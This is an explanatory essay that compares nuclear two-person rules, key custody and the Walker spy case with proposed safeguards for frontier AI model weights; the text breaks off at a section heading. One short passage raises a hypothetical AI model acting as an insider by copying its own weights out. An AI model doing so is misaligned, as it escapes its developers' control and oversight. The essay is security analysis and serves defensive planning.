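# Two-person integrity and nuclear custody controls as templates for access to AI model weights

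## Background on nuclear surety and model weights

Governments guard nuclear weapons, launch codes, cryptographic keys and bomb-grade material with rules meant to stop any one person from misusing or removing them. In the past few years, security specialists have proposed similar rules for the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Weights are the numbers that training produces. They can be stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer.

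### What weights are and where the copies sit

A language model turns one piece of text into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good, so the finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for in data, computing power and research. The US research organization RAND examined how to protect weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and much of the later debate uses that report's terms.

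The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes apiece takes up two terabytes, and RAND already put frontier models in the terabyte range in 2024. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes more than four hours, which gives somebody a chance to notice. RAND counts bulk as an advantage for the defender, since an engineer can memorize a model's design but not its weights. However, someone could still carry two terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive.

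A model's weights always exist in more than one copy. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chips fail, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a full set of the current weights from which the run can restart. The developer stores the finished weights and keeps backups. To answer users, each group of inference servers (the machines that run the trained model) loads its own copy into memory, and a popular model needs many groups. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, starts from one copy and produces another. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, also need direct access to the weights. RAND also describes a case in which the weights leave the developer's premises because a separate organization runs the model on its own machines.

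Some of these places are less safe than others. Thiergart (2025) reported in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that some weights were still stored on researchers' laptops, though the practice would probably become less common. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways attackers get around a defense, since they can take the same file from somewhere other than a well-guarded server. RAND also notes that people hardly ever need to read the whole file. Software reads it constantly, but most users and staff need only the model's output, so a developer can put a narrow interface between them and the weights.

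Theft of a model's weights matters because the thief needs little else to run the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The thief also needs computing power and the architecture, the layout that determines how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's account checks, filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and those safeguards are part of the weights, but Thiergart points out that a thief can remove them.

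Once model weights leak, no one can recall them. A developer can change a stolen password, but a stolen model keeps working even after the developer trains a new one. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

### Nuclear surety

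The US nuclear establishment uses "surety" to mean the combined measures that prevent accidental or unauthorized use of its weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition and treats it as the combination of safety, security and control. People in the field speak more loosely of the "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always work when the President orders its use and never detonate otherwise.

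Surety also requires that weapons "always" work when their use is authorized. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) lists "degradation of weapon effectiveness" among the things surety has to rule out, alongside accidents and unauthorized detonation. A lock that kept out the authorized crew would therefore be a surety failure. Nuclear controls are already a compromise between keeping people out and letting them in quickly, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to adapt them to a commercial product in constant use.

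Four standards, which the Defense Department restated in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), sit at the base of the system. In plain words:

1. A weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately pre-arm, arm, launch or release a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
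3. None of those steps may happen by mistake, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones such as a fire or a crash.
4. Nobody may gain access or take action without authorization, "by physical or digital means", where this could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launch or release.

The first and third concern accidents. The second and fourth concern people, and they are the ones that bear on stolen or misused weights.

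The fourth standard is also the one that changed. The older version, set out in a Department of Defense (2014) manual, required only "adequate security". In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, which announced the new text, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and the department attributed the revision to its growing reliance on digital technology. So nuclear surety has also had to address software threats, and rather recently. The change will not be fully in force until the department revises its manuals. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, still shows the 2014 manual, last amended in 2021, so the older wording probably still governs day-to-day practice.

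The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance. The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the weapons, takes a similar view in its order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026). For accidents, the order limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions and before the weapon receives the signals that enable it. It also requires two independent measures against every credible accident sequence, so that the second still works if the first fails. For theft and deliberate misuse, its surety standards call for preventive measures but set no probability limit, presumably because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a trusted technician will steal or misuse a weapon.

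### Four kinds of guarded asset

"Nuclear controls" covers rules for quite different things, and a rule that works for one of them may make no sense for another.

A nuclear weapon is a large object with a serial number, so anyone counting the weapons can tell if one has been taken. The rules for nuclear weapons are mostly about custody, which the Defense Department defines as responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of weapons and for access to them.

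Missile crews cannot launch until they receive a code from outside. A permissive action link, a coded lock in or attached to the weapon, prevents arming until someone enters the right combination. These launch and unlock codes are information, so someone can copy one without removing anything. But a stolen code does no damage by itself, because the thief still has to get to the weapon.

Cryptographic keys protect the messages that carry orders and codes. They too are information, though for much of their history they came on paper tape, cards or other physical carriers that a custodian could lock up and sign for. The Defense Department has one instruction for nuclear coding equipment and a separate one for communications security, and the National Security Agency sets minimum standards for protecting cryptographic material.

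Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium from which a bomb gets its energy, comes in bulk, so its custodians have to weigh and assay it as well as count containers. Because these measurements have errors, a thief might take small amounts over time without being detected, but would still have to build a weapon.

Weights are like codes and keys in that a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched. They are closer to the weapon in that a thief needs only computing power to use them, which anyone can rent, whereas a stolen launch code is useless without a missile. No item on the nuclear list is both as easy to copy and as useful on its own.

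### The insider

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose account or cooperation an attacker has obtained. The attacker might, for example, take over an honest employee's laptop or blackmail an employee. Activity on the server looks the same in all these cases, so RAND expects measures against disloyal staff to also work against outsiders with stolen credentials.

Fences and guards do little to stop someone who is authorized to be inside, so the Defense and Energy Departments screen people before they take up nuclear duties. The screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the personnel file and an interview, and the departments continue to evaluate people afterwards. They also enforce a two-person rule, under which nobody works on a weapon without a second qualified person present. The Defense Department bars people with access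 to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways of bypassing a weapon's protections, from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. Combining that knowledge with access to a weapon is dangerous, so the department keeps the two apart even in people it trusts.

AI companies have the same problem with far fewer controls. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Its list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes both sophisticated insiders and nation states in its threat model for data centers that hold weights. Thiergart's example was a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, and the method would have been much the same for weights.

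Thiergart also wants developers to treat AI models as insiders, since a model working inside a company's systems might misuse its access, for example by copying its own weights out. This stretches the usual meaning of "insider." Nuclear custody rules were developed with people in mind and have no obvious counterpart for an asset that might try to remove itself.

### RAND's five levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a system at that level can probably withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints the attacker categories behind the scale and renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5 where they apply to weights.

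| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough upper scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
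| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure |

SL3 is the first level that addresses insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. Insiders working for a foreign intelligence service are harder to stop and fall under the top two levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

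In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, says developers can now use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running trained models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. That conclusion does not extend to training and research, where people change the code constantly. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some further behind.

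### The SL5 Task Force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, borrows most directly from nuclear and cryptographic practice. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force is part of the institute and divides its technical work among groups for machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. About 100 people take part in this work, including security engineers from frontier developers. The task force aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them adopt it within six months of deciding to.

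The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March 2026 as version 0.1. It is an overlay, a set of additions to the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards institute NIST, and it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It is not binding. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but under the draft's terms this does not imply endorsement. NIST (2026) included the standard in a workshop on AI data center security, alongside a talk on a RAND standard for SL3.

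Thiergart and colleagues apply the term two-person integrity, which comes from the rules for cryptographic keys, to AI facilities. In the hardened areas that house protected systems, two authorized people must be present at all times. They argue for requiring a second person, at least where someone approves an operation on weights, partly because private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can. This partly reverses the nuclear logic, since the military adds a second person to people it has already screened heavily, while an AI company would add one partly to make up for weaker screening. If the vetting is poor, both people might be untrustworthy.

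A rule about who must be physically present also covers only part of the problem, because weights mostly move through software with nobody in the room. Permissive action links, custody chains, seals and material accounting raise the same difficulty. The question is which of these controls carry over to weights, in what form, and on what assumptions. For example, a control might depend on a developer being able to know how many copies exist, or on the person who approves a request understanding what it will do.

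## The two-person rule and the no-lone zone

The two-person rule forbids anyone to reach or act on a guarded asset without a second authorized person present. The US Air Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles and bombers, calls it the two-person concept and sets out the details in its 91-series instructions on nuclear surety. According to the main one, *DAFI91-101* (2020), the concept is meant to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorized to a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. A critical component is a part that could help arm, launch or retarget a weapon if someone bypassed or tampered with it.

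The word "incorrect" covers honest mistakes, which the second person is also there to catch. The aim has become more modest over time. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the aim was to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" such an act. The newer wording seems more accurate, since a second person makes tampering harder to do and easier to notice, but not impossible.

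### What the second person must be able to do

A commander authorizes the members of a two-person team, and a supervisor verifies that they qualify. Each member must:

- hold certification under the personnel reliability program, the Defense Department's screening for nuclear duties;
- know the surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure promptly;
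- have completed nuclear surety training;
- have the task as an assigned duty.

The rule is demanding because each person must be able to detect a wrong act by the other. Suppose a technician is replacing a component in a warhead while a security guard with a clearance and an unobstructed view looks on. The guard wouldn't recognize the error if the technician connected the wrong cable, so the pair does not satisfy the rule. Similarly, a trainee can't serve as the second person for an expert unless the trainee would catch the expert's error. In practice, the Air Force has to supply two people who understand the job even when only one of them does the work.

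This requirement may have come fairly late. In *Two-Person Control*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, Pedersen (2017) compares a 1979 Navy-sponsored report, which lists a two-man rule without the requirement, with Air Force instructions that go back to at least 1993 and include it. Pedersen concludes that just watching someone work was no longer enough.

The Air Force trains people before they start nuclear duties and again every 15 months, with a closed-book test on which they must score at least 80 percent. It also bars two people from forming a team if both hold only interim certification.

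The second person has to be close enough to see what is happening and to intervene. The Air Force requires team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong act and to report any deviation at once. They must continue until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon. Officers at missile launch centers carried sidearms and had authority to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorized launch, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*.

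### No-lone zones

A rule about acts is hard to apply in practice because someone has to know in advance which acts are dangerous, and a second person has to be present for each of them. The Air Force addresses this by applying the two-person concept to whole areas, called no-lone zones, that contain a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. Nobody may be alone there with access to those items, whatever the reason for the visit, so the rule covers an electrician fixing a light as well as a technician working on the warhead.

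A violation occurs when a lone individual has the opportunity to tamper with or damage the item, which the Air Force defines as having the time and physical proximity needed to do so. Personnel must report the violation even if nobody touched anything. A person may therefore enter a lavatory inside the zone alone if it gives no access to the weapon and a two-person team outside knows where the person is and why. A momentary breach doesn't count if nobody had time to tamper with or damage the item.

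The Air Force marks no-lone zones at their internal entry points and forbids signs on the outside because they would show a stranger where to look. The person controlling entry can't also be one of the two people inside. One approved way to store an unattended critical component is in a vault inside a no-lone zone, with two locks on every entrance and no individual able to open both. Motion and door detectors cover the openings and report to a remote post staffed around the clock.

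If two-person control of a critical component lapses, the Air Force must certify the component again before using it, by checking that it still works as designed. Recertification is sensible when somebody might have altered a device, but it would be useless when somebody might have copied model weights, because the original file would still pass every test.

The zone also relies on the assumption that a person has to be near the asset to harm it, which is true of a warhead but not of model weights.

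### Controls that look similar

People often confuse the two-person rule with four other controls that also involve more than one person. The differences show up when a technician needs to open a container with a warhead inside.

| Control | How it works at the container | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Two qualified people stay with the warhead throughout, and either can stop the work | Both might collude, or both might miss something |
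| Separation of duties | One office orders the work, the technician does it, and another office checks the records | The technician is alone with the warhead |
| Split knowledge | Two people each know one of the two combinations that open the container | One of them can walk away once it is open |
| Dual signature | Two officials sign the work order | Neither official sees the work |
| Escort | A qualified team accompanies a technician who isn't qualified to be part of one | The escorts may know less about the job than the technician does |

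Separation of duties is the control most often treated as the same as the two-person rule. Pedersen reports that banks use the term "segregation of duties" for two-person control, and quotes a US bank regulator's manual that requires two or more individuals to complete a transaction. But those individuals can act at different times and in different places, and each may see only one part of the transaction. This works for a payment because the bank can hold it between steps, but not for an open warhead, where the damage might happen within a single step.

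Unlike the two-person rule, split knowledge gives no protection once the holders have combined their parts. However, the Air Force uses it to keep the whole secret from two-person teams as well as individuals, so it protects better against two people working together. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibit any individual, courier team or installation team from having a combination of launch codes that reveals what someone would need to enable or launch a weapon.

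Dual signature comes from checks, where a bank may require two officials to sign for a large sum. The signers approve a description of the work, and what happens at the container could differ from it. Software that requires a colleague to approve a request is closer to a dual signature than to the two-person rule, unless the colleague also watches what the requester does next.

An escorted visitor doesn't count toward the two people the rule requires, so a job that needs an outside specialist takes at least three. The Air Force requires the escorts to be able to detect a wrong act.

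### A Minuteman launch crew

The best-known use of the rule is the pairing of officers who control Minuteman missiles. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, 90 of these officers go on duty each day in pairs at 45 underground launch centers, and together they are responsible for 400 missiles.

Officers spend most of a shift waiting, and one at a time may sleep. The Air Force can permit this under the two-person rule because the officer who is awake has little to act on. Numbered seals protect the launch panels and other critical equipment, and a two-person team inspects them at every crew change. The authenticators, secret material the crew uses to check that an order is genuine, stay in a locked and sealed container. The Air Force requires both officers to be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act if that container is unlocked with the authenticators inside, if the seals on a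 panel are in doubt, if the blast door is unsecured or, with narrow exceptions for certain commanders, if anyone else is in the room.

The National Park Service describes how officers at Delta One, a Cold War launch center in South Dakota, would have carried out a launch order from outside. An alarm would sound, and the two officers would hear a coded message over the speaker. After verifying it, they would unlock a safe and take out two launch keys. The safe had two padlocks, one for each officer, so that neither could get the keys alone. Each officer would then insert a key and turn it. Under the current rules, both officers must authenticate the order before the crew sends any command to enable or launch a missile.

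Wellerstein (2018) writes in *Two-man rule* that American silos enforce the rule physically, by requiring two keys to be turned within a short interval at points too far apart for one person to reach both. The supporting quotation is about the Titan II, not the Minuteman. The Minuteman layout depends on the date. The University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016) describes the center as it was in about 1968 and covers later consoles separately, so a description of where the officers sat and what they turned may not hold for today's crews.

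Other crews could still block two officers who agreed to launch without an order. At least two launch centers in a squadron normally monitor each missile, and each must be able to inhibit a launch by sending a command that blocks it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must immediately start inhibiting the launch. If only one center has sent a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the others a chance to notice and intervene.

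If only one center can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, this outside check is gone, so the Air Force normally requires the center's crew to clear the launch codes from their own panel and keep only the inhibit code. At higher states of readiness, the center may receive a working launch panel, but then two full crews must be on duty there and both must authenticate the order. The protection therefore goes well beyond two people with two keys. A corrupt pair would also need the launch code and half an hour in which nobody else reacted.

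### From bullion safes to warheads

Two-person control is much older than nuclear weapons, and Pedersen traces it to the protection of money. In 1855 a British railway company was carrying gold worth £12,000 from London toward Paris in safes with two locks, each with a different key. According to Pedersen, the company kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves got a wax impression of the London key from an insider and made one of the Folkestone key, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. They took the gold during the journey. The original keys never went missing, and nobody noticed the theft until officials weighed the boxes in France.

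This was probably not two-person control in the modern sense. Pedersen also cites an account from 1859 in which three people each held a set of both keys. If that is right, any of the three could have opened a safe alone, and the company was mainly keeping the keys off the train. The theft is still instructive for anyone guarding weights, because the thieves succeeded by copying the keys and leaving the originals in place.

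The oldest guidance Pedersen found on preventing abuse by keyholders is a September 1904 report on safe-deposit companies by a committee of the American Bankers' Association. It recommended that a company keep no key to a box after renting it out, that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed the vault, and that a second person confirm the hour set on the time lock. The committee complained about attendants who handled both keys while the customer was out of sight. Its main concern was liability. A company with a careful procedure could defend itself in court when a customer reported a loss.

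By 1914 one company had told Illinois courts that opening a safe-deposit box took two keys or combinations, its own and the customer's. This is arguably a better check than requiring two employees, because the customer and the company have opposing interests, whereas two technicians from the same unit may be friends.

Pedersen couldn't identify a particular procedure that nuclear practice grew from. The earliest nuclear document in the review is President Kennedy's June 1962 memorandum on coded locks for weapons in NATO hands.

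### Three design questions

Pedersen boils the design of two-person control down to three questions:

1. What is the threat to the asset?
2. How should the control fit that threat?
3. How does the organization know that the people who operate the control are protecting their own access?

For a Minuteman crew, the threat is an officer who tries to launch without an order. The controls are both engineered (locks, separated keys and timers) and human (two officers who check the order and each other). To protect the officers' access, the Air Force screens them and splits the codes. Pedersen treats protecting access as the open-ended problem, since whoever vets the guardians needs vetting too. Gangs have also robbed vaults by threatening both keyholders, which no background check would have prevented.

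The questions are useful for weights because the first has more than one answer. An engineer might copy the file or alter it so that the model misbehaves. A second person would have to watch for different things in each case, and a developer that hasn't decided which one it fears can't say what the second person needs to know.

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are probably a closer match for an AI company than a missile base, and many of their researchers have resisted the two-person rule. Pedersen cites a 2009 report to the US Defense Department that listed the rule as a possible improvement against insiders but called it onerous, costly and physically dangerous for the second person. The report argued that using the rule for monitoring lowered morale by treating everyone as a suspect, and that video could detect and deter insiders better. A federal advisory board on biosecurity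 repeatedly declined to recommend requiring the rule and left the choice to each institution. Resisting the rule also carries risks. In January 2009 a researcher left a high-security Canadian laboratory with 22 vials of Ebola virus material, and its managers didn't know the vials were missing for almost four months.

### What the rule does not cover

The Air Force allows departures from the two-person concept when an emergency threatens people or the security of a weapon. Its missile rules still require a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency. The Air Force also bars pilots with interim certification from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may do so alone.

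The two-person rule doesn't require anyone to concur with the President's decision to use US nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense describes the President as the sole authority for employing them. The launch crew checks that the order is genuine but doesn't judge whether it is wise. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, distinguishes authorization, which comes from the President or a lawful successor, from intent, which the crew signals by turning the keys. At launch, the two-person rule governs only intent.

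Other arrangements have given the people at the scene a real veto. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain believed that war had started and that he should fire a nuclear torpedo. Anderson writes that firing it required the agreement of the three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

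If an AI company copied the American rule, two engineers could follow every step correctly and still send a copy of the weights wherever the chief executive told them to. To protect against that, the company would have to give someone else the right to refuse.

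## Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys and the Walker spy ring

Two-person integrity is the US military's version of the two-person rule for cryptographic keys, meant to stop anyone from being alone with them. It is probably the part of Cold War practice that an AI company can learn most from, because keys, like model weights, are information and can be stolen by copying. If a sailor photographs a list of keys and puts it back in the safe, the next inventory will show nothing missing.

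### Why keys resemble weights

A cipher machine scrambles a message according to settings, called the key, that the sender and receiver share and change often. A navy puts identical machines on hundreds of ships and must expect an enemy to get hold of one eventually, so the secrecy of its messages depends on the key.

A language model divides up in a similar way. The architecture and chips correspond to the machine, and the weights to the key. A thief needs both, but the machine is easier to get. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship carrying a working KW-7, a cipher machine that the US Navy used for much of its teletype traffic. There is no direct evidence that the Soviet Union received this machine, but there is plenty of indirect evidence that it went to a research center south of Moscow. At about that time, an American sailor began selling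 the keys to the Soviets.

An expired key is worth stealing long after the Navy has stopped using it, because a new key protects only new messages. Anyone who recorded last month's traffic can still read it with last month's key. The comparison with model weights therefore holds even though the Navy replaces its keys all the time and a stolen model goes on working. Old checkpoints and retired models are also worth stealing, because a thief can still run them even if their developer has lost interest in them.

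Model weights are far larger than cryptographic keys, and a thief can use them without any further spying. A stolen key is useful only if the thief also intercepts messages encrypted with it.

Cryptographic keys are also a closer match to model weights than secrets in general are. In 1979 Ronald Pelton left the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and then sold the Soviets what he remembered. Having a second person present while he worked couldn't have prevented that. But years of key cards, like weights, are too much to memorize, so a thief has to copy them, and a second person might see it happen.

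### What Walker and Whitworth did

John Walker was a Navy communications specialist who worked in message centers and had custody of keys. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), an article by a Navy captain that the U.S. Naval Institute first published in 1989, dates the start of Walker's spying to 1967 at the latest. However, Walker may not have contacted the Soviets until January 1968.

After a key expired, the sailor responsible for it had 72 hours to destroy it. Walker copied the key cards and then destroyed them as required. Every few months he left the copies at a dead drop, a hiding place where a Soviet officer could collect them without meeting him.

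Before Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend in the same line of work. Whitworth kept supplying keys until he retired in the early 1980s. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael, who stole Navy documents. The ring sold keys for the KW-7 and several other machines. One of these was the KW-37, which protected the fleet broadcast, a one-way stream of messages from shore stations to ships. The Soviets paid Walker more than $1 million, and Whitworth received about $400,000.

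A tip from Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed the ring, which no audit or inspection had caught. She contacted the FBI in November 1984, but she was an admitted alcoholic and the bureau did nothing at first. Agents in Norfolk took her more seriously and asked the NSA to look at Walker's Navy file. The NSA replied that if Walker was a spy, the country had a big problem. The FBI tapped his phones, and on May 19, 1985 its agents followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of classified documents beside a telephone pole. They arrested him at a motel early the next morning.

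A few people had suspected for years that something was wrong. Soviet ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Richard Haver, a Navy intelligence analyst, noticed from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have, and sometimes wondered privately whether the Navy's communications were secure, but he had no proof. Smith suggests several reasons why nobody pursued the idea. There was usually another explanation, such as a careless telephone call. Replacing the Navy's cipher systems worldwide would have been immensely expensive. The NSA, which was responsible for securing them, may also have been biased against finding that they had failed.

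The German navy had made a similar mistake in the Second World War. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded its submarines, repeatedly asked whether the British were reading his messages, and the service responsible for the ciphers reassured him. An AI company would have the same temptation if a rival released a suspiciously similar model, because it could always conclude that the rival had trained the model independently.

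### How much damage the ring did

Estimates of the damage differ widely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer. In June 1985 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, called the probable damage very serious but not catastrophic, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. Watkins also argued that anything the ring had passed on about missile submarines was already out of date.

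That summer KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko told the FBI that Walker's material had enabled the KGB to decipher more than a million messages. The U.S. Naval Institute version of Smith's article calculates that this is more than 160 messages a day for 17 years. Yurchenko knew about the case only because the KGB had briefed him to investigate how the Americans caught Walker, and he returned to the Soviet Union that November. He also claimed that thousands of people worked on the material. In 1994 a Russian who said he had run the effort put the staff at 25 and described the daily output as low, but nobody has confirmed either account.

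Smith thinks the Soviets could probably have read more than a million messages. But many were probably months old by the time anyone deciphered them, so their tactical value was doubtful. Smith believes the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about its own technical inferiority and the next generation of American weapons. An expert witness at Whitworth's trial went much further and said the losses could tilt the strategic balance, perhaps irrevocably.

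The Navy's signals intelligence units used separate keys, which the ring did not get because no member had the clearance to handle them. Dividing secrets in this way limits what any single thief can take. A developer can't easily divide model weights this way, because each group of servers that runs a model needs the same complete set.

### The rules on paper

Two-person rules already existed when Walker was copying keys. The fullest description of them is in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the report of the DoD Security Review Commission, often called the Stilwell Commission after its chairman, General Richard Stilwell. Defense Department policy required two witnesses to sign a certificate whenever someone destroyed top secret material, and normally one for secret material. The commission found that many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced these requirements.

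In 1975 the department also dropped a safeguard meant specifically for keys, which had required people who handled cryptographic material to get formal authorization and sign a statement acknowledging their special responsibilities. The program covered hundreds of thousands of people, and the department decided that its small benefits didn't justify the paperwork. Ending it probably made little difference to Walker, who had been selling keys for about seven years while it was in force. By 1985, according to the DoD Security Review Commission, the department was formally monitoring the trustworthiness and stability of people with access to nuclear weapons but of nobody else, including the sailors who handled the keys to the fleet's messages.

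Were the rules bad, or did people just ignore them? Smith takes the second view and argues that the NSA's procedures would have protected the keys adequately if everyone had followed them. Laura Heath, an Army major, came close to the opposite conclusion in a study of the fleet broadcast between 1967 and 1974. The blog post *masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) identifies it as a 101-page master's thesis for the Army's Command and General Staff College. Schneier (2009), in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, reprints the abstract, in which Heath concludes that the design of the system made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent a rogue insider. She gives four reasons:

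- Investigations of personnel were cursory, often late, and based more on hunches than on firm criteria.
- Far too many people had access to keys and other sensitive material.
- Auditors used methods that could not detect illicit copying, "even in theory".
- Several organizations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them.

The third point is the most important for weights, and Heath seems to be right about it. Even if the Navy had strictly enforced the two-witness rule, and two honest sailors had watched every card go into the shredder and signed the certificate, Walker would still have had the copy he made the day before. The rule covered only the few minutes in which a key was destroyed. To stop him, the Navy would have had to keep him from being alone with the key at any earlier time, including the three days between its expiry and its destruction.

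Strict accounting can encourage a thief to copy documents rather than keep them. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel in 1984 and 1985, carried documents out of his office in a briefcase. His handlers copied only the ones he had to account for, so that he could return the originals.

In the comments under Schneier (2005), an earlier post about Heath's thesis, several Navy veterans object that she says the fleet broadcast used the KW-7, when it used the KW-37. One of them, who had operated both machines, adds that Walker also sold the keys for the KW-37, so the mistake doesn't affect her argument about security. That seems fair, because her argument depends on how sailors stored, counted and destroyed key cards, and much less on which machine they put them in.

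The Navy also had an early warning that custodians could steal the material they handled. According to the Naval Investigative Service, the FBI arrested Navy yeoman Nelson Drummond in 1962 while he was with two Soviet intelligence officers. Drummond was responsible for receiving, filing and disposing of classified material at his unit in Rhode Island, and he had been taking documents from the unit.

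### What changed after the arrests

The Navy responded within weeks. In June 1985 its secretary, John Lehman, announced that it would cut the number of people with security clearances by 10 percent and eventually by half. Nearly 900,000 of the Navy department's one million people held clearances. The Christian Science Monitor also reported random searches on ships and in buildings, better protection for papers awaiting destruction, and strict enforcement of the existing rule that two people be present when secret documents were destroyed. In an order to its installations, the Navy suggested that compliance with these procedures might have kept classified information from the Soviets. It is doubtful that the destruction rule would have done so, since Walker copied the cards beforehand. Protecting papers before their destruction would have helped more, but only if someone other than Walker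 had been responsible for them.

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger set up the Stilwell commission on June 25, and it reported on November 19 with 63 unanimous recommendations. Four of them bear directly on a trusted person working alone:

- Recommendation 15 would bring back special authorization for cryptographic access, this time only for people with continuing access to large quantities or highly sensitive uses. They would have to agree to a lie-detector test about espionage if asked.
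- Recommendation 17 would create a reliability program for the most sensitive posts, modeled on the one for nuclear personnel but less structured.
- Recommendation 23 would tighten control of copying machines, for example by letting only designated clerks use them or by requiring two people to be present. It also called for long-term work on controls built into the machines.
- Recommendation 32 would stop employees from working alone where top secret or special access material was in use or in storage, though the heads of defense organizations could grant waivers.

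Only Recommendation 23 addresses copying itself. It is also the closest to what an AI company would need, because it is much easier to block the copying of a file on a server than it was to block the copying of a page on a 1985 photocopier.

The Navy presented its June measures as a response to the Walker case, but the case's influence on the DoD Security Review Commission's recommendations is less clear. The commission began work after the arrests and received detailed briefings on espionage prosecutions, but it avoided citing pending cases as the basis for any particular recommendation so that it would not jeopardize the trials. Neither recommendation 23 nor recommendation 32 can therefore be traced to Walker with certainty, though both seem to fit the case well.

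The link to the Walker case is firmer for keys, since the case led to a 1988 decision to emphasize two-person control of them. A retired Navy cryptologist who comments on Bruce Schneier's blog as Boyd also remembers the requirement as part of the aftermath, and calls it "a scheduling nightmare". This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the official account.

Other reforms would probably have come anyway. Before the NSA knew about Walker, an internal study under David Boak had concluded that keys were highly vulnerable and that the government should make every effort to protect them better. The agency had also found that the Navy was sending six times as much traffic on its KW-7 and KW-37 networks as was safe, and technicians had begun designing a modification. Walker's arrest sped up this work and increased demand for machines that could receive their keys electronically.

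### How two-person integrity works

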